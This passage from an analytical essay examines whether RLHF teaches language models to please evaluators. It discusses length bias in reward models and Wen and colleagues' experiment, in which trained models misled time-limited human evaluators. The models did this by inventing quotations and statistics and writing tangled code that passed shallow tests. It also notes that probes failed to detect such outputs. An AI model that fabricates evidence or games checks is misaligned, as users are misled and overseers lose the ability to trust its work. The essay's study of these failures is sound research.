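A sceptic could say that the policies in the length studies were exploiting a faulty reward model rather than pleasing raters, and that the raters' preferences were mostly not the cause of the longer answers. WebGPT's raters preferred longer answers only slightly, which doesn't suggest that they wanted answers more than twice as long. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* similarly observes that the growth in length after training far exceeds the skew in the preference data.

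Wen and colleagues distinguish between the reward model's score, human evaluators' approval, and whether the answer is correct. We need to keep these separate to assess this objection, because training can raise some while lowering others.

| What happened | Reward model's score | Human approval | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy improved | up | up | up |
| It learned to please the reward model | up | flat or down | flat or down |
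| It learned to please people | up | up | flat or down |

Stiennon and colleagues' over-optimised summaries belong in the second row, because raters liked them less as their predicted scores rose. Singhal and colleagues' policies are harder to place, because no person judged their answers or checked them for correctness. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers rated a small trained model's long answers about as highly as ChatGPT's much shorter ones, so long answers may well have pleased people too. But that study didn't check whether the long answers were correct, so we can't put them in the third row.

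The sceptic is therefore probably right about much of the growth in length on WebGPT. This matters because, as Wen and colleagues argue, a policy that fools only the reward model does less harm. People can recognise its bad answers and reject them. Fooling people is also harder. The policy is trained on the reward model's scores, with no human ratings of its new answers, so an exploit learned from those scores fools people only if it happens to work on them too.

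Wen and colleagues classify Singhal and colleagues' result as reward hacking that misleads nobody. They describe the policy trained on Stack Exchange votes as producing long answers of lower quality. This description doesn't quite match the result, because AI judges preferred the policy's answers to the supervised model's, and nobody tested whether the answers would mislead people.

But the objection does little to weaken the second and third steps. If a reward model can turn a slight lean in the labels into a strong preference, developers may inspect their labels, find little wrong, and still train a policy with a serious fault. Casper and colleagues had listed this problem separately from that of mistaken raters. Length bias is good evidence that training teaches models to please evaluators if reward models count as evaluators, but weaker evidence that it teaches them to please people.

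### A bias that anyone can see

Length bias is also unusually easy to notice and correct. Developers can count tokens, penalise long answers or adjust the reward model. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* reports a correction that made answers less verbose without making them worse. Developers can't measure an error they haven't noticed, so their success with length bias may be a poor guide to how well they would handle hidden errors.

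This is a strong objection to using length bias as evidence for the fourth step. But length bias also suggests that even visible faults can be hard to fix. Researchers had measured the effect of length by 2020, yet it distorted a public leaderboard in 2024, and some later corrections went too far the other way.

Simple penalties also tended to fail, partly because a fixed penalty per token can remove only a straight-line relationship between reward and length. *Bias Fitting* found that reward rose almost in a straight line with length for short answers, more slowly for medium ones, and erratically for long ones. Researchers could at least discover this problem by plotting reward against length.

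Length's visibility may also be why policies exploited it, because a reward model learns simple features most easily. But a reward model can still encourage errors that are too subtle for it to detect. If raters tend to overlook mistakes in answers that cite statistics, the reward model can learn to score statistics highly. Training then rewards the policy for adding statistics, whether or not they are true.

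### Padding without any intention to deceive

It would be odd to call a padded answer a lie. The policy from the WebGPT experiment wrote seven sentences about why adults don't roll out of bed, and nothing suggests it was trying to fool anyone. Someone worried about scheming AI systems could reasonably say that padding has little to do with that concern.

The first three steps don't require any intention, though. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, whatever the reason for their scores. Best-of-N sampling also lengthened answers, and it never changed the model that wrote them, so the model couldn't have learned any intention from it.

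The fourth step may not require intention either. Training can come across an error that evaluators miss and reinforce it, as happened with the robotic hand. Cotra's stronger claim requires more, because her Sycophants pursue approval itself and would look for new ways to get it when circumstances change. A policy that had only a habit of writing at length would keep doing so even for an evaluator who liked brevity, whereas a Sycophant would switch to shorter answers.

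We can't tell these two apart from the length studies, because Singhal and colleagues trained a separate policy for each reward model and didn't test whether any policy adapted to another evaluator. The model that Beigi and colleagues trained to exploit length cheated more on programming tests, which may be a sign of a more general tendency. But they set out to train a model that finds exploits, so their result isn't a good guide to what ordinary training produces.

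### Errors that human evaluators missed

Wen and colleagues trained models with ordinary RLHF methods, had people judge the models' answers, and compared those judgments with an answer key, an experiment the length studies had not run.

In one task, the model had to answer a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two possible answers and arguing for its choice. Wen and colleagues started with a supervised model based on Llama-2-7B and trained it with PPO against two reward models, one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena and the other to people's judgments of arguments about such passages.

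The second task was programming, with a 7-billion-parameter coding model. There were too few human judgments to fit a reward model, so the researchers watched how people checked programs. These people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers imitated this with a training reward that gave full marks to any program that passed the two easiest of a problem's tests. Problems had 34 tests on average. The reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts and another's.

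The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgments, and none of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Questions, Arena reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
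|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong answers that people approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| All judgments that were mistaken | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so these results belong in the third row of the earlier table. The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, which makes the comparison fairly clean. With the task-specific reward, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

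The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on actual correctness, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This makes the flawed reward a more likely cause of the misleading answers than PPO.

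On the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained one did it more convincingly. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of the statistics in a made-up quotation. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their tests instead of reading the code. One such program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the supervised model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. Sharma and colleagues had suggested something close to this a year earlier, when they wrote about bugs that people can't detect.

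Some features of the experiment made people easier to mislead. Most people need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, but the evaluators had three. The programming reward was designed to copy people's superficial checks, so a policy that learned to pass those checks was likely to mislead people too. Still, the time limits were fairly realistic. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers usually had about a minute per comparison, and the Arena votes behind one of the reward models came from ordinary users.

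Length may also have contributed, since the invented quotations added text and a reward model fitted to Arena votes could easily have learned to favour longer answers. Wen and colleagues' main results don't separate the effect of length from that of false evidence.

The experiment is good evidence that RLHF can produce errors that people with limited time will miss. It doesn't test the other half of the fourth step, that the problem gets worse as models become more capable, because Wen and colleagues used only one size of model for each task. Humans were also capable of finding the errors, since people without a time limit had supplied the answer key for the reading questions.

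Tests of this kind remain uncommon. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and concluded that current work doesn't evaluate how people perceive the answers. It is easy to count automatically how often a model agrees with a user, but that count doesn't show whether anyone believed the answers.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs automatically with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activations. An earlier version of the method had almost perfectly identified flawed programs (AUC 99.3%) from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. On the programs from ordinary RLHF, even the best version Wen's team could build did little better than guessing.
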